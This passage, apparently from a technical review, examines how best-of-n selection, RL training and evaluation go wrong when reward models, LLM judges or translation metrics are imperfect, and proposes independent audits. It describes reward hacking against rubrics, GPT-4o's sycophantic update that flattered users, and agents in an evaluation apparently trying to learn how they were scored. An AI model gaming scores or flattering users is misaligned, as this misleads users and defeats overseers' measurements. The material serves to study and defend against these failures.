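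Scorers trained on the same preference data are likely to share errors. If the data contain almost no examples of a convincing invented citation, five reward models trained on them may all give it a high score, and then taking the average or the lowest score will not help. In 2023 Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that combining scorers reduced overoptimisation. Later that year Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that reward model ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

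The more recent results on LLM judges fit that conclusion. In Pombal and colleagues' test, voting reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Voting also did not help against the maths errors that Iyengar's judges shared.

*From Curiosity to Caution* calls combined reward models impractical because each one is expensive to train. This matters less for an operator who can use several small public models, which are already trained and need to process each candidate only once. Finding scorers whose errors differ is harder. An operator can check for this by measuring how often the scorers give high scores to the same bad responses from the service's own generator.

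### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

With a single scorer, an operator can try to identify the responses on which it is least reliable, which are often the unusual ones. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* measures how unusual a response is and subtracts a penalty from its score. It works in four steps:

1. The generator writes ordinary responses to a set of prompts. These need no labels.
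2. As the reward model processes each response, the researchers record the numbers that one of its internal layers produces.
3. They train a second, smaller network, the predictor, to produce the same numbers from the same text.
4. In use, the system compares the predictor's numbers with the reward model's for each candidate, and subtracts a multiple of the squared difference from the score.

The predictor was trained only on ordinary responses, so it should predict well for those and badly for strange ones. A large error is therefore a sign that the response may be unlike the reward model's training data. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used similar errors for the opposite purpose, to reward a system for exploring unfamiliar situations.

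The researchers tested this with Llama 3.2 3B as the generator and a reward model called OASST. They trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested it on other GSM8K problems, harder maths problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the share of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Rule | GSM8K: best n / 512 | MATH-500: best n / 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best n / 512 |
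|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. It also raised the peak, which limiting n could not have done. The paper describes accuracy as rising with every increase in n, but its figures show it falling 1.5 points between the peak and n = 512.

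On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy with the score alone fell to 1.7%, and using the penalty alone to choose the most familiar response did better than any combination of the two. With many candidates, the scorer must have been favouring features that went with wrong answers. The penalty alone was also best on MATH-500. The penalty isn't wholly independent of the scorer, because it relies on the reward model's internal numbers, but those numbers were evidently still useful for recognising ordinary responses even where the score was misleading.

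Part of the gain may come from formatting. The instructions for GSM8K required the final answer on a marked line at the end. For a question about laundry, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 candidates was long, made an arithmetic mistake and left out that line. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. For another question, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. The format is a real requirement here, but an operator could check it with a simple rule. The experiment doesn't show how much the penalty would add after such a check.

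The full-sized predictors had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones but gave lower accuracy at large n, probably because they also predicted well on unusual responses. The choice of numbers to predict mattered more. Accuracy at n = 512 reached 81.0% with the reward model's internal numbers but never exceeded 74.9% with those of a random network.

The method can't tell whether a response is unusual because it is bad or because it is good. A short, original proof may get the same penalty as nonsense. The method also doesn't help with errors the generator often repeats, such as common misconceptions. It is better suited to a service whose good answers resemble one another than to one that asks for original ideas.

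### Staying close to the generator's usual output

Other rules, called *regularised best-of-n*, subtract a penalty from the score when a response departs from the generator's usual output. Ichihara and colleagues tested three versions. The first penalises responses to which the generator gives a low probability. The second penalises responses whose meaning is far from that of the other candidates, as measured by a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. The third penalises very short responses by subtracting β/length, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

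The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write 128 candidates per prompt and used five scorers on three datasets. They tuned each penalty's strength on separate prompts. They then used a reference scorer to compare each rule's choice with that of plain best-of-n, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Penalty | Win rates over 15 combinations of scorer and dataset |
|---|---|
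| Low probability | 13.9% to 50.0% |
| Distance from other candidates | 49.0% to 62.2% |
| Short length | 49.9% to 54.8% |

The probability penalty never beat plain selection, probably because the generator gives shorter responses higher probabilities, so the penalty favours brevity instead of quality. A version that drew responses at random did even worse, although it has a theoretical guarantee that covers the worst possible scoring errors within a certain range. Ichihara and colleagues suspect the real errors lay outside that range.

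The distance penalty is a useful safeguard against a very bad scorer but adds almost nothing to a decent one. Its best result, 62.2%, came with a scorer whose rankings on that dataset had a correlation of only 0.09 with the reference scorer's. A random candidate beat that scorer's choice 52.7% of the time. The next-best result, 57.1%, also came with a scorer that had a very low correlation. In the other 13 combinations, the distance penalty stayed between 49.0% and 52.5%.

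The length penalty gave small gains in most combinations and is easy to add. But if the reference scorer favours longer responses, some of those gains may not reflect better quality.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a rule that directly limits how much more likely selection can make any response. They call it inference-time pessimism. It makes a response

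max(0, (score − c)/β)

times as likely as it would be without selection. The operator chooses β, and the system uses the candidates' scores to set the cutoff c so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the scores are percentiles and β is 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8. The highest-scoring response becomes (1 − 0.8)/0.02 = 10 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile becomes 5 times as likely, and the system never delivers one below the 80th. To apply these odds, the system goes through the candidates in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its factor. In this example, it always accepts a candidate at the very top and accepts one at the 90th percentile half of the time.

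Sriraman and Block (2026) propose an even simpler rule in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. The system generates n candidates, takes the top 1/M by score, and delivers one at random. With n = 256 and M = 16, it picks from the top 16. The table shows how much more likely each rule makes responses at four percentiles. Except for best-of-n, the figures assume a very large number of candidates.

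| Rule | 50th | 85th | 95th | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 10 |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 10 | 0.07 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10 |
| Inference-time pessimism, β = 0.02 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The first four rules treat responses in much the same way, but the largest factor always equals n in plain best-of-n, while in the others it stays at about 10 however many candidates there are.

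In the earlier example of a scorer that overrates a rare flaw, picking at random from the top 16 of 256 candidates, rather than taking the top one, cuts the rate of flawed responses from 92% to 16% and raises average quality from −1.63 to about 1.4. Quality stays at that level as n grows, provided the system still picks from the top sixteenth. Plain selection peaks at 1.22, with 13 candidates. The random pick is therefore only modestly better than best-of-13 while using about twenty times as many candidates, and the operator still has to choose M.

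### Whether best-of-n is optimal

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result even with the ideal n. A year later, Sriraman and Block proved that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, apart from a logarithmic factor. The results are compatible because the two papers use different measures of the scorer's errors and the system's success.

Huang and colleagues measure the scorer's error as the average squared difference between score and true quality over the generator's ordinary responses. Let ε be the square root of that average. The aim is to make the expected quality of delivered responses as high as possible. A standard inequality shows how far selection can magnify the scorer's error. The average error among delivered responses is at most

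√C × ε

where C is the average, over the generator's ordinary responses, of the square of the factor by which selection changes each one's probability. For best-of-n with finely graded scores, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05. The limit is then 0.14 for best-of-16 but 1.12 for best-of-1,000, which guarantees nothing. With inference-time pessimism at β = 0.02, it stays at about 0.13 however many candidates there are.

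The weakness of best-of-n is that a larger n makes the candidates more likely to include both a rare excellent response and a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues found that, ignoring constants and logarithms, expected quality can fall short of an ideal system's by about ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of n. Their rule reduces this shortfall to about ε, which no rule can improve on in the worst case. If ε is 0.001, the shortfalls are roughly 0.01 and 0.001.

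Sriraman and Block measure the scorer's error as the share of random pairs of responses that it ranks wrongly. A pair counts half if it is tied in either the scorer's ranking or the true one, but not both. They measure success by the *win rate*, how often a delivered response is better than a fresh one from the same generator, with ties counting half. They proved that best-of-n falls short of the ideal win rate by at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first grows roughly in proportion to n times the ranking error, and the second shrinks as n grows, because more candidates make it easier to find responses as good as an ideal system's. No other rule can guarantee a much smaller shortfall than best-of-n with the best choice of n.

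Selection can achieve a high win rate while lowering average quality. Suppose an ordinary answer has a quality of 0.80, and selection delivers answers of quality 0.82 in 95% of cases and worthless ones, with a quality of 0, in the other 5%. The win rate is 95%, but average quality falls to 0.78. Huang and colleagues' proof relies on rare responses like these, which can greatly change average quality but affect few comparisons.

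Scoring error can also be large by one of the two measures and small by the other. Doubling every score leaves the ranking error unchanged but can make the squared error very large. If most responses are almost equally good, tiny errors can reverse many comparisons while the squared error stays close to zero.

When answers are simply right or wrong, whatever maximises accuracy also maximises the win rate, because the win rate is 50% plus half the increase in accuracy. If selection raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, for example, the win rate is 60%. Huang and colleagues likewise expect well-tuned best-of-n to be nearly optimal for such tasks.

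This may explain why the paper's experiments found only small differences. They compared inference-time pessimism with plain best-of-8,192 on three sets of questions, using four scorers and responses generated by Phi-3 Mini. Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest gain was on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest scorer, where plain selection lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single response and pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest scorers on GSM8K, plain selection was slightly ahead.

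The comparison also favoured the new rule, because the researchers chose the best β for it but did not choose the best n for plain best-of-n. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly matched or beat the new rule in those experiments, or needed fewer candidates to do as well. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticises inference-time pessimism as too cautious because it treats all unusual responses as equally suspect.

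In both theories, too large an n can lower quality when the scorer is imperfect, and a separate limit on selection can prevent this. They differ on whether such a limit works better than choosing the right n. Sriraman and Block proved that inference-time pessimism can be far worse than their rule when the aim is a high win rate. One likely reason is that inference-time pessimism depends on the size of the scores, whereas win rates depend only on their order.

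Which theory applies depends on how much harm a bad response can do. Win rate suits a writing assistant, where people can say which of two drafts they prefer but quality has no natural unit. Expected quality suits the bank or a medical adviser, where one disastrous answer can outweigh many slight improvements. To use expected quality, the operator must put numbers on the harm, which a reward model trained only on preferences cannot supply.

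Neither theory is precise enough to set n. A scorer that ranks 85% of pairs correctly has a ranking error of 0.15. The guarantee is uninformative once this error multiplied by n exceeds 1, which happens from seven candidates onwards. Yet the overall accuracy of Yano and colleagues' scorers was still rising at 8,192 candidates. The proofs allow for the most harmful errors possible, and real scorers' errors are usually much less harmful.

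For a fixed number of candidates, an operator should therefore compare any new rule with best-of-n at its best n, tuning both on the same labelled data. Sriraman and Block expect plain selection to remain the usual choice. A separate limit is more useful when n varies, for example when the system generates more candidates for hard requests or while computers are idle. The operator can then set M or β once, and a larger n won't increase the selection pressure beyond that limit.

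## When the same score also trains or evaluates the system

The selection rules described so far leave the generator unchanged, and choosing a setting for any of them requires a separate measure of true quality. In practice, developers often train the generator on the same scores that the filter will use, or report those scores as evidence that the system works. Either practice can remove most of the filter's value while its scores still look good.

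### Training away what the filter catches

Suppose 30 of every 100 responses are bad and a filter catches 24 of them, a catch rate of 80%. If it passes every good response, users get 76 responses, of which 6, or 7.9%, are bad. The developers then train the generator on the filter's output until it no longer writes anything the filter would reject, but otherwise writes as before. Now 7.9% of the generator's responses are bad, and the filter catches none of them.

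Users are no worse off, and the system saves the computing it used to spend on rejected responses. But an operator who still believes the filter catches 80% of bad responses will expect only 1.7% of delivered responses to be bad, when the true figure is nearly five times as high.

Training can also make things worse. It rewards the generator for responses that pass, whether because they are now correct or because their faults are now harder to detect. If half of the 24 caught responses become good and the other half become bad ones that the filter misses, 18 of every 100 responses will be bad, and all of them will reach users.

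Developers can cause the same problem without reinforcement learning, by *fine-tuning on selected winners*. For example, the generator writes four candidates per prompt, and the developers continue its training on the highest-scoring ones. If it learns to imitate them perfectly, each new response is equivalent to the best of four original ones. The best of four new responses is then equivalent to the best of 16 original ones, and five rounds amount to picking the best of 1,024, although no round compares more than four candidates per prompt. If the scorer overrates a flaw found in 1% of responses, as in the earlier example, the share of flawed responses would rise to 4%, 15%, 47% and then 92% over four rounds. Real generators imitate imperfectly, so each round would probably have a smaller effect.

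An operator should therefore measure the catch rate again after every update, using the new generator's responses. Training on one scorer and filtering with another also helps, but only if the two make different mistakes.

### Why training finds flaws that sampling misses

Best-of-n can only choose among the responses the generator happens to write. Suppose a scorer gives its highest scores to responses that combine five odd features, each of which appears independently in 1% of responses. Only one response in 10 billion has all five, so a service using best-of-64 would encounter one about every 160 million requests. But if each feature raises the score a little by itself, reinforcement learning can add them one at a time. It makes the first feature common, then the second, and so on. Each new feature already appears in about one in 100 of the responses that have the earlier ones, so training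 never depends on a rarer event.

Training the generator on one prompt also affects its responses to others, because the same parameters produce them all. A reassuring phrase that raised the score of an answer about fees may start to appear in answers about mortgages.

Consistent scoring errors are especially dangerous in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an LLM judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise can decide which of four candidates wins, but it favours no particular kind of response, so it largely cancels out over thousands of training steps. But a bias towards long answers pushes the generator to write longer ones at every step.

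### Training against rubrics

Gao and colleagues saw true quality rise and then fall under reinforcement learning, as it did under best-of-n. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI have since found a similar decline with LLM judges that follow rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. During training, one judge, either the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, decided which criteria each response met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, used only for evaluation, checked responses against the same criteria.

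Before training, GPT-4o-mini looked like a reasonable judge, agreeing with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly marking only 10% as met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. On medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%.

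The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest on HealthBench at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. Its training score was still rising near the end, so developers who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop training. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving on HealthBench at the final check.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds of mistakes. For both, the most common was to credit a criterion with several parts when the response met only one of them.

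Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse responses if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the medical model trained using the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

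The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, which put about 90% of their weight on things a response should contain and less than 9% on errors and unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, so a rising HealthBench score doesn't rule out this problem. The evidence is limited because the panel members are language models and the researchers did only one training run per setting.

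Developers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method called Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the generator never trains on the same rubric twice. This may limit the damage from one badly worded criterion, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* itself tries to repair the rubrics before training starts.

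### Selecting and evaluating translations with one metric

The second way to lose a filter's value is to use the same score to select responses and to measure their quality. The best evidence on this comes from machine translation, because researchers there routinely compare automatic scores, which they call metrics, with human ratings. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each text and used various metrics to pick one. Some metrics need only the source text and the translation. Others compare a translation with a reference translation. For these, the system used the other candidates as references and chose the candidate with the best average score, a method called *minimum Bayes risk decoding*.

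For comparison, the researchers used greedy decoding, in which the generator always writes the most probable next piece of text and the system doesn't choose between candidate translations. The table shows how five metrics changed when the researchers used one of them, MetricX-QE, to select translations.

| Metric used for evaluation | Greedy decoding | Selected with MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 |
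| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL (higher is better) | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| chrF (higher is better) | 57.2 | 49.3 |

The system picked the translations that MetricX-QE scored highest, so the MetricX-QE score was bound to improve. But scores from MetricX, XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL improved too, even though human raters judged the selected translations worse than the greedy ones. A developer who used one of those three as an independent check would have wrongly concluded that the translations had got better. Only chrF fell, but it is a poor check. It measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference, so it also gives lower scores to good translations that use different words.

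The raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. None of the eight individual metrics tested this way generally improved on greedy decoding, although choosing the candidate with the best average rank across several metrics did beat it. In one passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out that afternoon. Selection with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced a fluent but wrong translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet.

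Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, so it helps less now that generators already write fluently. If so, the benefit of a scorer can disappear as generators improve, even though selection still raises the score. Only one person rated each translation, so the human results are somewhat noisy.

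Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem *metric interference* in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. When they used the metric COMET to choose among 20 English-to-Chinese translations, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4. A gain that large would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. LLM judges had the same weakness. Using the judge Prometheus 2 to select Chinese-to-English translations raised the average rating it gave from 3.54 to 4.06, while the average COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

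They also tried to correct for the inflation. Their method uses unselected translations to learn how COMET scores relate to those of other metrics, then predicts what COMET score a selected translation should have had. It improved agreement with human rankings only from 0.678 to 0.685 on a scale from 0 to 1 when comparing the best systems, and had almost no effect over all systems, so it can't replace human ratings.

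Metric interference has also distorted rankings at WMT, an annual machine translation conference that holds a contest. In 2024, a system that selected translations with COMET came first in the automatic rankings for all 11 language pairs, but not in the human rankings. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combined three neural metrics with two LLM judges for most language pairs, adding the judges to reduce the advantage of systems that select with metrics. They noted that some contestants had already used the same judging method as a training reward.

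One of those contestants was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system. Its developers wanted their reward to reflect both human preferences and evaluation metrics, according to *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation* (2025). The reward included that judging method and a larger version of one of the ranking's metrics. The system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one of the language pairs that people also evaluated. Its results in the human evaluation were much more mixed, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues' *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025). It shared first place for English to Korean but ranked between 8th and 12th for English to Japanese. For English to Egyptian Arabic, it scored 3.2 out of 100, while GPT-4.1, which ranked well below it on the metrics, scored 77.0.

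The *Findings* suggest that the training reward may explain the difference between the automatic and human rankings. The Arabic result probably also has another cause. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and metrics that don't take the requested language into account would tend to miss this. Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic scores overstated its quality, but it was still a good system. People rated it best among the smaller open models for ten language pairs.

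Metrics can be least reliable when comparing the best candidates, which is where selection most depends on them. *In the Blind* (2026) compared three metrics with human ratings of WMT25 translations and found that the metrics agreed with people on only 56–58% of pairs. Among the translations that people rated best for each paragraph, two of the metrics correlated with the human ratings at only 0.07 and 0.17. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate all but obviously broken systems and to publish no preliminary automatic results.

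### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes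 favour agreeable answers.

Before release, results on OpenAI's evaluation datasets were generally positive, as were those from an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

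The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The A/B tests could not independently check the model, because they relied on thumbs-up ratings, direct preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward signal came from the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A model that learned to please users would tend to do well in both training and testing. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so how much the new signal contributed remains uncertain. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases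 over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

AI agents may also pursue an evaluation's score on their own initiative. In August 2026, the evaluator METR found that the main goal of agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be learning how it was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### Keeping an independent measure

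The most direct check is a blind human audit. Each week, people rate a random sample of delivered and rejected responses without seeing the scores or knowing which ones the system delivered. Their ratings show how many bad answers reach users and how many good ones the filter holds back. In the worked example, an operator who believed that 1.7% of delivered responses were bad would expect about 3 in a sample of 200. The audit would find about 16, far too many to be chance. It would also show that the filter had stopped rejecting responses because it could no longer detect bad ones, not because there were none left.

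The main drawback of human rating is the time it takes. In the 2025 WMT contest, raters averaged 23 to 101 seconds per passage, depending on the language pair, and most passages had roughly 100 words. At 90 seconds each, 200 responses take five hours, and checking legal or medical answers would take much longer. Raters may also disagree. The correlation between WMT raters ranged from 0.17 to 0.96 across language pairs.

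Audits of this size can't detect very rare errors, since 200 checks without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 1.5%. They also miss faults that raters overlook or even like, such as flattery. Asking raters specific questions helps. For example, raters are less likely to be swayed by a confident tone if they must check the fee in an answer against the bank's list.

A second scorer can cover many more responses than people can. The operator uses it only to rate a sample of delivered responses, never for selection or training. This requires one more scoring per sampled response. As the translation experiments show, a second scorer can share the first one's errors, so it should work differently from the first if possible. For example, a program that compares every fee with the bank's list would be a better check on an LLM judge than another LLM judge. When the two scorers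 disagree, someone still has to find out which one is right.

The second scorer also loses its independence if developers use it to make decisions. A team that tries 20 versions of a system and keeps the one the second scorer rates highest has done best-of-20 selection on that score. Human audits lose their independence in the same way if developers train on the results, so the next evaluation needs fresh samples.

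An operator can measure how much selecting by score helps by delivering the first candidate unscored for a random share of requests, while keeping filters for harmful content on. In the worked example, 30% of these unselected responses would be bad before training, compared with 7.9% of those that passed the quality filter. After training, both rates would be 7.9%, which would show the operator that the quality filter no longer had any effect.

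Delivering unselected responses for 2% of 10,000 requests gives about 44 more users a bad answer while the filter still works. Where that is unacceptable, the system can store the first candidate without delivering it, and people can compare it with the selected one. This protects users but doesn't show how they would have reacted to the first candidate. Small effects are also hard to detect in small groups. With 200 rated responses in each group and about 8% of them bad, a difference of less than about 5 percentage points could easily be chance.

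This comparison can't reveal harm from training, because both groups get responses from the same generator. To detect it, the operator would need to keep an older version of the generator and include some of its responses. Even then, if the operator compares only thumbs-up ratings, a sycophantic system may look like an improvement, as it did in OpenAI's A/B test.

Comparing two scorers as n grows can give an early warning. The operator generates a large pool of candidates for a few hundred prompts, rates them all with both scorers, and uses WebGPT's method to calculate the winners' average scores at every n. The warning sign is a second score that falls while the first keeps rising. A widening gap between the scores isn't necessarily a problem. In the earlier example of harmless noise, the score rises faster than true quality, so the gap widens even though responses get better.

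This check needs no human ratings, but it takes a lot of generation and scoring. It misses flaws that both scorers overrate and flaws too rare to appear in the pool, and an average over all prompts can hide a decline on some of them. The operator has to repeat the check after each training update, because a flaw that was absent from the old pool can become common through training.

During training, developers can plot both scores against the number of training steps instead of n. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no second scorer. The generator writes responses with the rubric in its instructions, and developers calculate how much the probability it assigns to those responses falls when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the generator learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In their four main training runs, the measure correlated with the panel's rubric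 scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 training steps of them. It is cheaper than a panel of judges, but because it depends on the same rubric, it can't detect a fault that the rubric leaves out.
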